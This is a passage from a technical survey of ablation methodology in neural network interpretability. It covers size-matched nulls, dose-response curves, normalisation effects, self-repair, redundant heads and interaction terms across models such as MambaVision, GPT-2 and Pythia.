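| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.04 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.07 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.11 | 4.22 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

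The mean content effect is close to zero in every model. In MambaVision the individual effects are small, whereas in the two attention-only models large positive and negative effects cancel out. In DeiT-Small's second layer, ablation caused a drop of 9.7 points and the null a drop of 5.4, so most of the content effect of 4.2 must come from the direction of the intervention. The large effects in the attention-only models therefore show that the method can detect content effects.

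If the information in MambaVision's blocks made little difference, the variation in damage between blocks must have another cause, and part of it is where the perturbation enters. Perturbations of about 19% of the stream's length caused a loss of 0.58 points at one attention block and 0.08 at one Mamba block. Every Mamba block comes before the attention blocks in its stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of block type from that of depth.

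One shuffle would have given misleading results. In MambaVision-B, three blocks had content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points after one shuffle, but 0.00 to 0.09 after ten. The estimate for Swin-T's first block fell from 1.65 to 0.32. The results also depended on the reference distribution. On higher-resolution images, the mean content effect was 0.23 points when Kousar and Zia recalculated the replacement means at that resolution, but about zero when they reused the old ones. Using the base model's means for a fine-tuned model could hide a content effect in the same way.

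For some blocks, whether ablation did more damage than the null also depended on the output measure. Ablating the last attention block of MambaVision-T lowered accuracy more than its null did, but lowered the log-probability of the correct class less. Kousar and Zia attribute the differences in log-probability to changes in confidence, because the nulls closely reproduced the effect of ablation on the correct class's rank among all 1,000 classes.

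### Scaling the content effect by the damage

A block that costs 0.1 points when ablated can hardly have a content effect of 4 points, so small content effects in MambaVision may just reflect small damage. To allow for this, Kousar and Zia calculate a *content share* for each model:

R = √[ Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d² ]

The sums run over blocks. C is a block's content effect, d is the damage from its real ablation, and v is the sampling variance of C. Squaring prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling, but the square of a noisy estimate is too large by v on average, so the formula subtracts v. Without noise, two blocks with damages of 3 and 4 points and content effects of 1.5 and −2 would have R = √(6.25/25) = 0.5, although their mean content effect is −0.25.

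This scale largely changes the contrast between the models. MambaVision's shares of 0.20 to 0.42 are similar to Swin-T's 0.24, and only DeiT-Small's is much higher, at 0.91. Kousar and Zia conclude that MambaVision is unusual mainly because losing any one block does so little damage. They don't claim that its blocks lack content effects that other models have.

Even the contrast with DeiT-Small is weaker than it looks, because it depends heavily on one layer in each model. Ablating DeiT-Small's first layer caused a drop of 1.4 points, while the null caused a drop of 10.1. That difference makes up about three quarters of the model's numerator, although it shows only that the shuffled push was especially harmful. Without that layer, DeiT-Small's share falls from 0.91 to about 0.46. Swin-T's first block makes up 70% of its denominator, and without that block its share rises from 0.24 to about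 0.43. With both excluded, the two models have almost the same share. A content share should therefore come with the results for each block, and with separate totals for blocks where the ablation did more damage and blocks where the null did.

### Ablating groups of blocks

Kousar and Zia detected the information in MambaVision's blocks by ablating several blocks together. Ablating all the blocks of one type had an effect 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of their individual effects, depending on the model and type. In MambaVision-T, ablating all six attention blocks lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum.

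A null for a group of blocks has to match the alignment of their pushes as well as the size of each one. Two pushes of length 1 have a combined length of 2 if they point in the same direction, but only 1.4 if they are perpendicular. Shuffling each block's push differently destroys this alignment, so Kousar and Zia also tested a null that preserves it by using the same shuffle for every block in a stage. For the six attention blocks, this raised the damage from the null from 4.2 to 7.8 points. The remaining content effect was 12.8 points, still far larger than the effect measured for any single block in the model.

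Alignment explained much more for pairs of blocks. Of the four pairs whose joint damage most exceeded the summed damage from ablating each block alone, only one had a significantly larger excess than its aligned null. Single-block tests can therefore miss information that a group carries together, but extra damage from ablating two blocks at once is weak evidence of such information unless the null preserves the blocks' alignment.

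Removing a mechanism from all blocks at once gave a similar result. Mamba blocks adjust their processing to the input. In MambaVision-T, fixing this adjustment at its average caused a drop of at most 0.23 points when done in any one block, but 1.14 points when done in all six Mamba blocks.

### A matched control for dictionary latents

With a dictionary, the control can be other latents instead of a shuffled vector. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use the same latents when they answer directly as when they write out their reasoning first. They ablated the latents that were active in both cases and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. For the control, they added random latents that were active only in the direct answer until the combined change to the activation vector was about the same length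 as in the original ablation.

Across five models and four sets of questions, ablating the shared latents lowered the probability by roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The matched control lowered it by 0.02 to 0.17, which Wang and colleagues describe as close to zero. That is a fair description for some models but not for all. They also ablated the most strongly active latents, equal in number to the shared ones, which had only slightly larger effects than the shared latents. On an easy science test, the results were:

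| Model | Most active latents | Matched control | Control as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.935 | 0.139 | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.366 | 0.173 | 47% |

The size of the intervention alone could therefore account for much more of the effect in Llama than in Qwen. Comparing the models' uncorrected effects would hide this difference.

### Which random perturbation is fair

Many studies use a uniformly random direction as the control, which is often too easy to beat. Suppose the stream has 2,000 dimensions, and the output responds equally to 100 of them and not at all to the rest. A random push spreads its squared length over all 2,000, so only 5% of it falls in those 100. By the quadratic rule, any push of the same length confined to the 100 dimensions produces 20 times as much KL, whatever information it removes.

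Mudarisov and colleagues found that, in real models, pushes of equal length changed the output by orders of magnitude more in sensitive directions than in insensitive ones. They also estimate that the number of directions that matter is far smaller than the number of dimensions in the residual stream. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that random pushes had no systematic effect on how often a model declined to answer, and attributes the effect of its abstention direction to the orientation of the push rather than its size. The random control supports that conclusion, but pushing along a different direction that the model uses might also have changed how often it declined.

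Some random controls don't match the size of the intervention. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes the part of the model's state that lies along a fitted direction, which reduced an unwanted behaviour from 21 to 9 cases out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing the part along a random direction left 19 and 23 cases. Both directions have length 1, but the norm of the perturbation is the length of the part removed. A typical state with 4,096 dimensions has only about 1/64 of its length along a random direction, and it may have much more along a fitted one. A matched control would subtract a vector as long as the part that the real ablation removes. *DV-Lens* (2026), which edits weights instead of activations, discards any control whose norm differs from the edit's by more than 2.5%. However, it draws only one control per edit, so it can't estimate how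 much the controls vary.

A stricter null uses the model's own activations. The researcher takes the component's outputs on two unrelated prompts, neither of which should be the one under test, subtracts one from the other, and rescales the difference to the length of Δ. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that moving an activation towards another one changed the output more than moving it the same distance along the difference between two others. Moving towards another activation also subtracts some of the original, so it partly repeats the ablation.

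In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) use averaged differences of this sort as their most stringent baseline. They also found that models were more sensitive to directions that represent a concept, such as gender or wealth, than to mixtures of two such directions, which is one reason why random pushes may do less damage than meaningful ones of the same length. Their fitted curves imply that an even mixture has to be about 6% longer to have the same effect. That difference is small, but it may be larger for a random push, which mixes many directions.

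The choice between nulls depends on the claim. If the ablation does more damage than a shuffled push, the direction matters. If it also does more damage than a rescaled difference between the component's outputs, removing this information does more damage than a typical change in what the component writes. The second test can be too strict, because the difference may cause spoofing of its own.

### Subtracting the null

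The content effect is defined as if damage were the sum of one part due to size and another due to content. In a nonlinear model the parts may not add in this way, and the content effect can still depend on size. Suppose that in models A and B the real ablation has the same effect as a random push twice as long, and that damage equals the square of the effective length. The real ablation has length 1 in model A and length 2 in model B.

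| | Real | Null | Difference | Difference / real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Model B | 16 | 4 | 12 | 75% |

Model B's content effect is four times as large as Model A's, although the removed information matters equally in both models once the size of the intervention is accounted for. The control matches the intervention's size within each model but not between models. Dividing the content effect by the ablation's damage corrects for this when damage grows quadratically with the intervention's size. However, the ratio is unstable when the ablation does little damage, and it has no simple meaning when the control does more damage than the ablation. Floor effects also matter, because the content effect is zero if both the ablation and its control reduce a model to chance.

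### Measuring a dose-response curve

A researcher can check how the effect depends on the size of the ablation by applying only part of it, adding tΔ for several values of t from 0 to 1. Plotting the effect against the length of tΔ gives a *dose-response curve*. If doubling the length quadruples the KL, the quadratic rule holds over that range.

With a curve for each model, the researcher can compare effects at equal relative norms. For example, suppose ablating a head has an effect of 0.9 in model A and 0.1 in model B, with relative norms of 0.3 and 0.1. Scaling model A's ablation to a third of its size brings its relative norm down to 0.1. If its effect is then also 0.1, the models are equally sensitive at that norm, and the ninefold difference comes entirely from the larger ablation in model A.

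In language models, the curve of effect against intervention size often starts with a flat stretch. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured the change near the end of the model. Rotation keeps an activation's length constant, but a 30-degree rotation still moves it by about 52% of that length. Small rotations had little effect, and larger ones had much more. If one model's ablation falls on the flat part of the curve and another's falls beyond it, rescaling the effects by a fixed power of the norm cannot correct the comparison.

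Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried to summarise each curve by the perturbation size needed to reach a common threshold. They abandoned this because sensitivity varied between directions by a factor of up to about 70, so the curves for the least sensitive directions never reached the threshold and those for the most sensitive reached it almost immediately. Two models could differ in the same way, so it is safer to compare them at several perturbation sizes that both curves cover.

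The shape of a curve can also come from the output measure. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that KL divergence rose in a step even when the activation changed steadily just before the final matrix, where no later layers could cause the step. A flat stretch in KL therefore does not by itself show that later layers corrected the perturbation.

Large doses can make the output impossible to score. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), only 72% and 77% of the responses could be parsed at the strongest dose of two kinds of steering, so the results at that dose describe only those responses. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) offers a way to set an upper limit by finding the strongest dose at which the text's average fluency stays above a chosen score.

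Only the end of the curve, at t = 1, is an ablation. At t = 0.5 the component's signal is half as strong but still carries the same information, which later layers may be able to use. The rest of the curve shows how sensitive the model is to weakening the signal, but it can't replace measuring the effect of removing it.

### When size is part of the component's role

A component may write a large vector because the model relies on it heavily, yet all these corrections treat size as a nuisance. A latent's activation often reflects how strongly a feature is present, so removing a strong activation may take away more information. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found slightly larger effects when they chose latents by activation strength alone than when they chose latents shared with the written reasoning.

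Correcting for size can make models that work identically look different. Suppose fine-tuning doubles a head's output and halves the weights with which later layers read it. Apart from a slight change in normalisation, the model behaves as before, and ablating the head to its mean has the same effect. But the perturbation norm has doubled, so the effect per unit of norm halves. The content effect would probably fall too, because the null perturbation is now twice as long and does more damage to computations that don't use the head.

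The uncorrected effect is therefore the right starting point for asking how much worse a model would do without a component's information. A size-matched null tests whether another perturbation of the same size would have done as much damage. If model A has the larger uncorrected effect but not the larger content effect, ablating the component does more damage in A, but this does not show that A depends more on the component's information.

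## Comparing layers within a model

If a model depends equally on a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 20, their ablation effects can still differ just because of where the heads are. The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, so a perturbation of fixed size is smaller relative to the stream in later layers. Each normalisation step after the ablation also rescales the ablated stream. An early ablation has more layers after it, which can amplify, spread or repair the damage.

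### The growing residual stream

Across the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, the stream's length grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. The stream would grow somewhat even if every layer wrote the same amount. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) models each layer as adding an independent random vector of length 1. Such vectors are nearly perpendicular, so after L layers the stream's length is about √L. After 16 layers it is about 4, and the next layer would have to write a vector of about that length to overwrite the stream's existing contents. Later layers tend to write longer vectors, so the stream grows faster than √L.

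This growth is the reason for comparing layers by relative norm, but relative norm doesn't suit the direct route to the output. The model normalises the final stream once before computing the logits, which scales a vector of a given length by the same factor whichever layer wrote it, so absolute norm is the better scale for the direct effect on the logits. A total effect also includes the routes through later layers, so dividing by either norm can't fully correct a comparison between layers.

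The direction of a component's output also matters. Removing a vector of length 5 from a stream of length 50 shrinks the stream by 10% if the vector points the same way as the stream, but by only 0.5% if it is perpendicular to the rest of the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the angle between each layer's contribution and the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, and found that it changes abruptly about halfway through the model. Ablations with equal relative norms in the two halves may therefore change the stream's length by different amounts.

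### How normalisation rescales what is left

A shorter stream matters because normalisation divides by its length. If an ablation shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller number, and everything still in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the resulting change in the correct token's logit when no later head or MLP responds:

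Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 and the factor stays the same, ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.5. If the factor falls so that S/S′ is 1.02, the other contributions grow by 2% and the logit falls by only 0.21. If S/S′ is 1.05, the logit rises by about 0.2, although the ablation removed a head that had contributed positively to it.

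The same formula applies to a logit difference, which is usually smaller than a single logit. If the right answer leads by 3 and the head contributes 0.5 of that lead, a rescaling ratio of 1.02 reduces the measured ablation effect only from 0.5 to 0.45. Comparisons between layers are therefore less sensitive to rescaling when the output measure is a logit difference.

Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens to which the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it. Only the normalisation could have caused this increase, because no attention or MLP layer follows the last attention layer in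 Pythia-160M. They estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

The effect of rescaling can be much larger when an ablation removes *massive activations*, a few entries of the residual stream that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. For example, a state might have the four entries (30, 1, 1, 1). RMSNorm, a standard normalisation, divides each entry by the root mean square, which is about 15, so each small entry becomes 0.067. Zeroing the large entry reduces the root mean square to 0.87, so each small entry instead becomes 1.15, about 17 times as large.

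Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, separated these two changes. They studied models that combine ordinary attention layers with linear ones, which need less compute, and zeroed the four largest entries of the first token's state before every ordinary attention layer. They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation denominator fixed at its value just before the deletion, which leaves the other entries unchanged at that step. The scores are average accuracies on four retrieval tasks.

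| | 340M model | 1.3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 28.91% | 47.07% |
| Entries zeroed, ordinary normalisation | 4.49% | 28.91% |
| Entries zeroed, denominator frozen | 15.23% | 22.27% |

Freezing the denominator raises the smaller model's score and lowers the larger one's, so amplifying the other entries evidently did extra harm in the smaller model and offset some of the harm in the larger. The smaller model loses more accuracy with ordinary normalisation (24.4 points against 18.2), but the larger model loses more with the denominator frozen (24.8 against 13.7). The order also reverses if each loss is divided by the model's intact score. Both models still lose a lot of accuracy with the denominator frozen, so rescaling causes only part of the damage.

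A similar reversal could occur between layers of one model. In these hybrid models, massive activations peak just before each ordinary attention layer, so the same kind of ablation would change the denominator much more there than a few layers earlier or later. It is also hard to build a size-matched control from the model's own entries. Su and colleagues looked for four other entries with the same combined length as the four they deleted, but the largest candidates typically had only 7% of that length in the smaller model and 17% in the larger.

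### Where the effect is measured

The apparent importance of early and late layers can depend on where in the model the researcher measures the effect of an ablation. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* zeroed dictionary latents that respond to a single word and its variants. It measured the effect on the word's logit at the output and on the predictions obtained by applying the final matrix to the residual stream at later layers. The table compares the first and last quarters of the layers.

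| Model and dictionary | Fall in logit, early | Fall in logit, late | Late ÷ early | Disruption of later layers, early ÷ late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.006 | 0.182 | 30 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 0.020 | 0.262 | 13 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 0.070 | 0.229 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 0.010 | 0.043 | 4 | 4 |

Ablations in late layers have a larger effect on the final logit, while ablations in early layers disrupt later layers more. The paper reports a 13- to 30-fold increase in the logit effect from early to late layers, but that range covers only Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma-3-1B, the increase is about three- to fourfold.

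Late latents write almost directly to the output, while an early latent's signal must pass through many layers that can change or replace it. This is a more likely explanation for the rise in Gemma-2-2B than the growing stream, which lengthens by a factor of only about 1.5 and so probably explains little of the rise.

The fall in disruption is harder to interpret because the figures are totals, and an early layer has more layers after it. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has on average seven to nine times as many later layers as one in the last quarter. If the total is a simple sum over later layers, this could explain most of the contrast in three of the four rows. Dividing each total by the number of later layers would show whether early ablations also disrupt each later layer more.

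### Self-repair

Self-repair complicates comparisons between layers because its strength varies with depth. Researchers first noticed it in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. When they ablated the heads that normally supply the name, other heads took over. They suspected that training with dropout had caused this. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour, which they called the Hydra effect, in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. When they ablated attention layer 18 on a factual prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer.

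One study ablated every layer of a 32-layer model on 1,209 factual prompts and compared each layer's direct effect with the changes in later layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the last layers' effects were almost entirely direct. When a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of the direct effect best predicted this compensation at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variation between prompts.

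Suppose that one of these middle layers and the last layer each have a direct effect of 1. If later layers restore 70% of what is lost when the middle layer is ablated, its total effect is 0.3. Only normalisation follows the last layer, so its total effect stays close to 1. Ordinary ablation would make the last layer look more than three times as important, even though the two layers contribute equally to the logit in the intact model.

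Part of this repair comes from other attention layers contributing more, and part comes from MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit but lower it less after the ablation. Attention accounts for more of the repair when the ablated layer is early, and MLPs account for more when it is late.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, they resample-ablated each head over a million tokens and defined self-repair as the change in the correct logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation lowered a head's direct effect by 0.5 but the correct logit by only 0.2, self-repair was 0.3. Many heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the correct logit ended up higher than before the ablation. This variation rules out a fixed correction, such as multiplying every middle-layer effect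 by three. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components, which they call *counterweights*, already oppose the ablated component's signal in the intact model, and that ablation just removes what they were opposing. To test this, they had four models judge whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect. They then gradually changed the signal in these neurons from its normal value to the value it takes for the opposite statement. The response of a backup mechanism that switches on after damage should stay flat and then rise, whereas a counterweight's response should change steadily.

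Most of the responses were nearly linear. Of the 81 later directions that the neurons could affect, 68 responded reliably, 52 by counteracting the signal and 16 by reinforcing it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of the response range. The evidence is good for this task, but Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions for their links to words about truth and falsity, and concede that another smooth curve might fit as well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the same rule.

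Ahmad and colleagues also attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, but the two figures come from different tasks and measures. Ahmad and colleagues used the difference between the logits of true and false answers. Rescaling affects this difference less than it affects a single logit.

A counterweight and a backup can produce the same ablation effect while implying different things about dependence. Suppose head A adds 2 to a logit:

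| | Counterweight | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Later component's contribution in the intact model | −1.4 | 0 |
| Its contribution after A is ablated | 0 | 1.4 |
| Loss from ablating A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss from halving A's output | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The last row assumes that the counterweight responds in proportion to A's output and the backup stays off until A's output falls below half. With a counterweight, A raises the logit by only 0.6 on balance, and the ablation measures this correctly. The ablation understates A's role when there is a backup, because the intact model gets the full 2 from A. A's direct effect is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them either. Partial ablation does, so it is worth running on both layers before attributing a small total effect to self-repair.

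### Two redundant heads

Redundancy can hide a component's effect even if no other component changes its behaviour. Suppose heads A and B, in different layers, both output 1 when they detect a name. A later MLP adds 4 to the right answer's logit if either head outputs 1, and a third head, C, adds 1 directly to the same logit. Setting the output of A or B alone to zero leaves the logit unchanged, so each appears to matter less than C, although zeroing both lowers the logit by 4.

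| Ablated | Logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 4 |

A and B together account for four fifths of the logit, but ablating either one alone causes no loss. Ranking the layers by single ablations therefore puts C's layer first and makes the other two appear irrelevant. The interaction between A and B is the joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses, 4 − (0 + 0) = 4.

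The results would be identical if B were a true backup that output nothing until A was ablated. To tell the cases apart, the researcher has to compare B's output before and after ablating A. B is redundant if its output stays at 1, and a backup if its output rises from 0 to 1.

### Interactions inside a single effect

Even an ablation of one component can include an interaction, because its effect depends on the rest of the model's state. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show this for counterfactual ablation. They compare two experiments:

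- *Noising* runs the clean prompt and gives one component its corrupted value. The fall in the output is the *natural indirect effect* (NIE).
- *Denoising* runs the corrupted prompt and restores the component's clean value. The rise in the output is the *pure indirect effect* (PIE).

"Indirect" here has a different meaning from the one used earlier. It covers everything that the change of prompt does through the component, including the component's direct contribution to the logits. The two effects are related by

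NIE = PIE + INT

where INT is the interaction between the component and the information that goes around it through the residual stream.

Suppose m is the component's value, b is the value of everything else, and the output is m + 2mb. Both values are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising m lowers the output from 3 to 0, so the NIE is 3. Denoising m raises it from 0 to 1, so the PIE is 1. The interaction is 2, because m contributes more when b is 1.

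The proof generalises this example. The stream at a given layer is the component's output plus everything else. Each part can take its clean or corrupted value, which gives four possible states, the corners of a parallelogram. Noising follows one side of the parallelogram and denoising follows the opposite side. If the output is linear in the stream, moving along either side changes it by the same amount and INT is zero. If the output curves, the slope along one side differs from the slope along the other. Adding up these changes in slope over the whole parallelogram gives

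INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, δ_B is the same difference for the rest of the stream, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The size of INT is at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the largest curvature on the parallelogram.

All three factors can change with depth. For example, the residual stream at the final token may hardly differ between the clean and corrupted prompts until attention has brought in information from earlier tokens, so δ_B may be small in early layers and large in later ones. The curvature depends on the computation that follows the layer. Two layers can therefore have the same PIE and very different NIEs.

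Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested the result on 1,000 pairs of prompts for the name task in GPT-2 small. As they moved six heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The correlation between the rankings of heads by NIE and PIE also depended on the choice of corrupted prompt. It was 0.919 when two names swapped places, but 0.509 when new names replaced the originals and none was repeated. In GPT-2 medium, the latter correlation was 0.15. On subject-verb agreement, where only one word changed between singular and plural, the correlation was 0.996 in GPT-2 small.

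Which ranking to use depends on the purpose. Head 9 of layer 9, which copies the right name to the output, has the largest PIE of any head (2.575), but its interaction of −2.281 reduces its NIE to 0.294, which ranks twelfth. The PIE instead understates the heads that detect the repeated name. No name repeats in the corrupted prompt, so restoring one of these heads alone has almost no effect. The nine heads that support this detection all rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one does by PIE.

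Researchers can therefore check a comparison between layers by running both the noising and denoising experiments. If layer 9 has a larger effect than layer 5 in both, the order doesn't depend on which prompt supplies the rest of the stream. If the order reverses, the researcher should report the two results separately. The exact decomposition doesn't apply to mean ablation, because no prompt produces the average state. The underlying problem still applies, because the effect of removing a component still depends on the rest of the stream.

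### What single-component patching can detect

Patching components one at a time may also be unable to distinguish two explanations of how a model works. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, study this by asking which internal states an experiment reaches. Suppose an early head A outputs a, and a later head B normally copies it, so b = a. Both are 1 in the intact model. Here are two hypotheses about the output:

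- Hypothesis 1: a + b
- Hypothesis 2: a + b + 3(a − 1)(b − a)

| Intervention | a | b | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 and hold B at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The extra term in hypothesis 2 is zero whenever A is unchanged or B follows A. One of these conditions always holds when patching one head at a time, so single-head data can't separate the hypotheses. Zeroing both heads wouldn't help, since B is already 0 when A is. The experiment has to change A without letting B follow, for example by ablating A while holding B at its original value. Researchers also hold B fixed in this way to measure A's direct effect.

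The problem grows with the number of components. If each component depends linearly on the earlier ones and the hypotheses are cubic polynomials, single-component patching misses 30.0% of the dimensions of the hypothesis space for two components and 71.4% for five. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the real activations scattered around the fitted lines, so single-component patching could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic hypotheses. But the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of the interaction of the type shown above was more than ten times as large under joint patching as under single-component patching.

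Being able to hide an interaction doesn't mean that the model has one. Kadu and colleagues tested this directly on two groups of heads in GPT-2 small, an earlier group that reduces attention to the repeated name and a later group that copies the other name to the output. They compared the effect of replacing a later head's output in two situations, with the earlier head intact and with it changed:

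T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Y is the logit difference, u and v are replacements for the earlier and later heads' outputs, and 0 means the head keeps its original output. If T is zero, the later head's effect is the same whether or not the earlier head's output is replaced. In the median run, T was 2.62% of the later head's typical effect, although the largest value within a run was typically 17.4%. The average stayed small on 24 new prompts. The comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because many of their interactions were too close to numerical noise.

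This test holds the later head's output fixed, so it shows that the two outputs combine almost additively, but not whether the earlier head changes the later head's output. In an ordinary ablation of the earlier head, the later head's output can change, so the measured interaction can be large even when T is close to zero.

### When joint ablation helps

Joint ablation is most useful when several components may do the same job, or when a component has a large direct effect but a small total effect. For example, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small among the 141 heads left after excluding the three main name-copying heads. Single-ablation effects barely separated the backups from the other heads, with an AUROC of 0.60. Scoring heads by how much their effects grew once the three main heads were ablated raised the AUROC to 0.94.

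Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that ablating head 2 of layer 10 alone lowers the logit difference by 0.05, but by 0.31 once the main heads are ablated. Head 2 of layer 11 changes from harmful to helpful, with its effect going from −0.36 to +0.24. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble the main heads show almost no change, so a documented backup head doesn't always become more important in this test.

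The joint effect can also be smaller than the sum of the separate effects when one component supplies the other's input, since ablating either one interrupts the same computation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this in all 36 pairings of heads that reduce attention to the repeated name with heads that help them find it. However, a joint effect larger than the sum does not prove redundancy. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the right answer's logit, and they do less harm once certain earlier heads are ablated. Ablating one of these harmful heads then removes less harm than it would if the earlier head were intact. The joint effect is therefore more damaging than the separate effects predict, although neither head backs up the other.

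Ablating a larger group of heads can have a smaller effect. Ablating the 26 heads in the name circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

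The order of ablations also matters. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve earlier tokens, one after another. With each removal, backup activity grew and the heads that normally suppress copying did so less. By the tenth removal, this suppression was almost gone, so reducing it further could offset hardly any more loss. A head removed late in such a sequence may therefore appear more important than an equally useful head removed early. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads didn't reproduce the backup response, so the response isn't simply caused by the loss of direct input.

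To compare two layers, a researcher can use this sensitivity to context by measuring both effects with and without the suspected backup heads:

| | Backups intact | Backups ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating layer 12 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Effect of ablating layer 22 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In this invented example, most of the gap between the layers disappears when the backups are ablated, so the gap mainly reflects repair. The second column shows effects relative to the model with only the backups ablated, and the backup set must be the same for both layers. As with MambaVision's blocks, a size-matched null for a joint ablation must also preserve the alignment of the pushes.

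Testing every combination of components is rarely practical. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and current models have many more heads. Researchers can use direct effects to narrow the search. They can ablate a component whose direct effect is much larger than its total effect, record which later components change their contributions, and then ablate only those components together with the first. They should choose the later components on separate prompts from those used to measure the final effect, because picking the components that respond most on the same prompts will exaggerate the repair.

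## Comparing a model with its fine-tuned versions

Ablating the same head in a base model and in its fine-tuned version can give different effects for reasons unrelated to how much either model relies on the head's information. For example, fine-tuning may have changed the head's average output, and whether the measured difference includes that change depends on which model's average the researcher inserts.

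### What fine-tuning can change

In the earlier linear case, a component has mean m and variance v, later layers multiply it by a weight w, and the effect is the average squared change in the output. The base model has m = 2, v = 1 and w = 1. Each row below changes one thing.

| Change during fine-tuning | Own-mean ablation | Zero ablation | Greater dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | – |
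| Mean falls to 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Variance rises to 4 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Later layers read the component twice as strongly | 4 | 20 | Yes |
| Every contribution to the output doubles | 4 | 20 | No |

If fine-tuning doubles one component's contribution to the output, the effect of ablating that component doubles. The effect also doubles if fine-tuning doubles the whole output, but then the component is no more important relative to the others than it was before. Dividing the effect by the intact model's output distinguishes the two cases. Fine-tuning also changes the model's skill and confidence, which limit how much an ablation can change the score.

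Fine-tuning can make later layers use information that the base model already represented. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions. On a task that involved judging whether statements, some of them negated, were true, simple classifiers trained on the internal states recovered the truth at or near ceiling in every model. Several base models' answers did not use this information, and post-training repaired those answers. Removing the truth information should therefore do little damage in those base models and much more in their post-trained versions. This would be a real change in dependence, which measuring only what the activations contain would miss. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers less accurate on average, although the classifiers could separate the two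 kinds of text well.

### Which model's mean to insert

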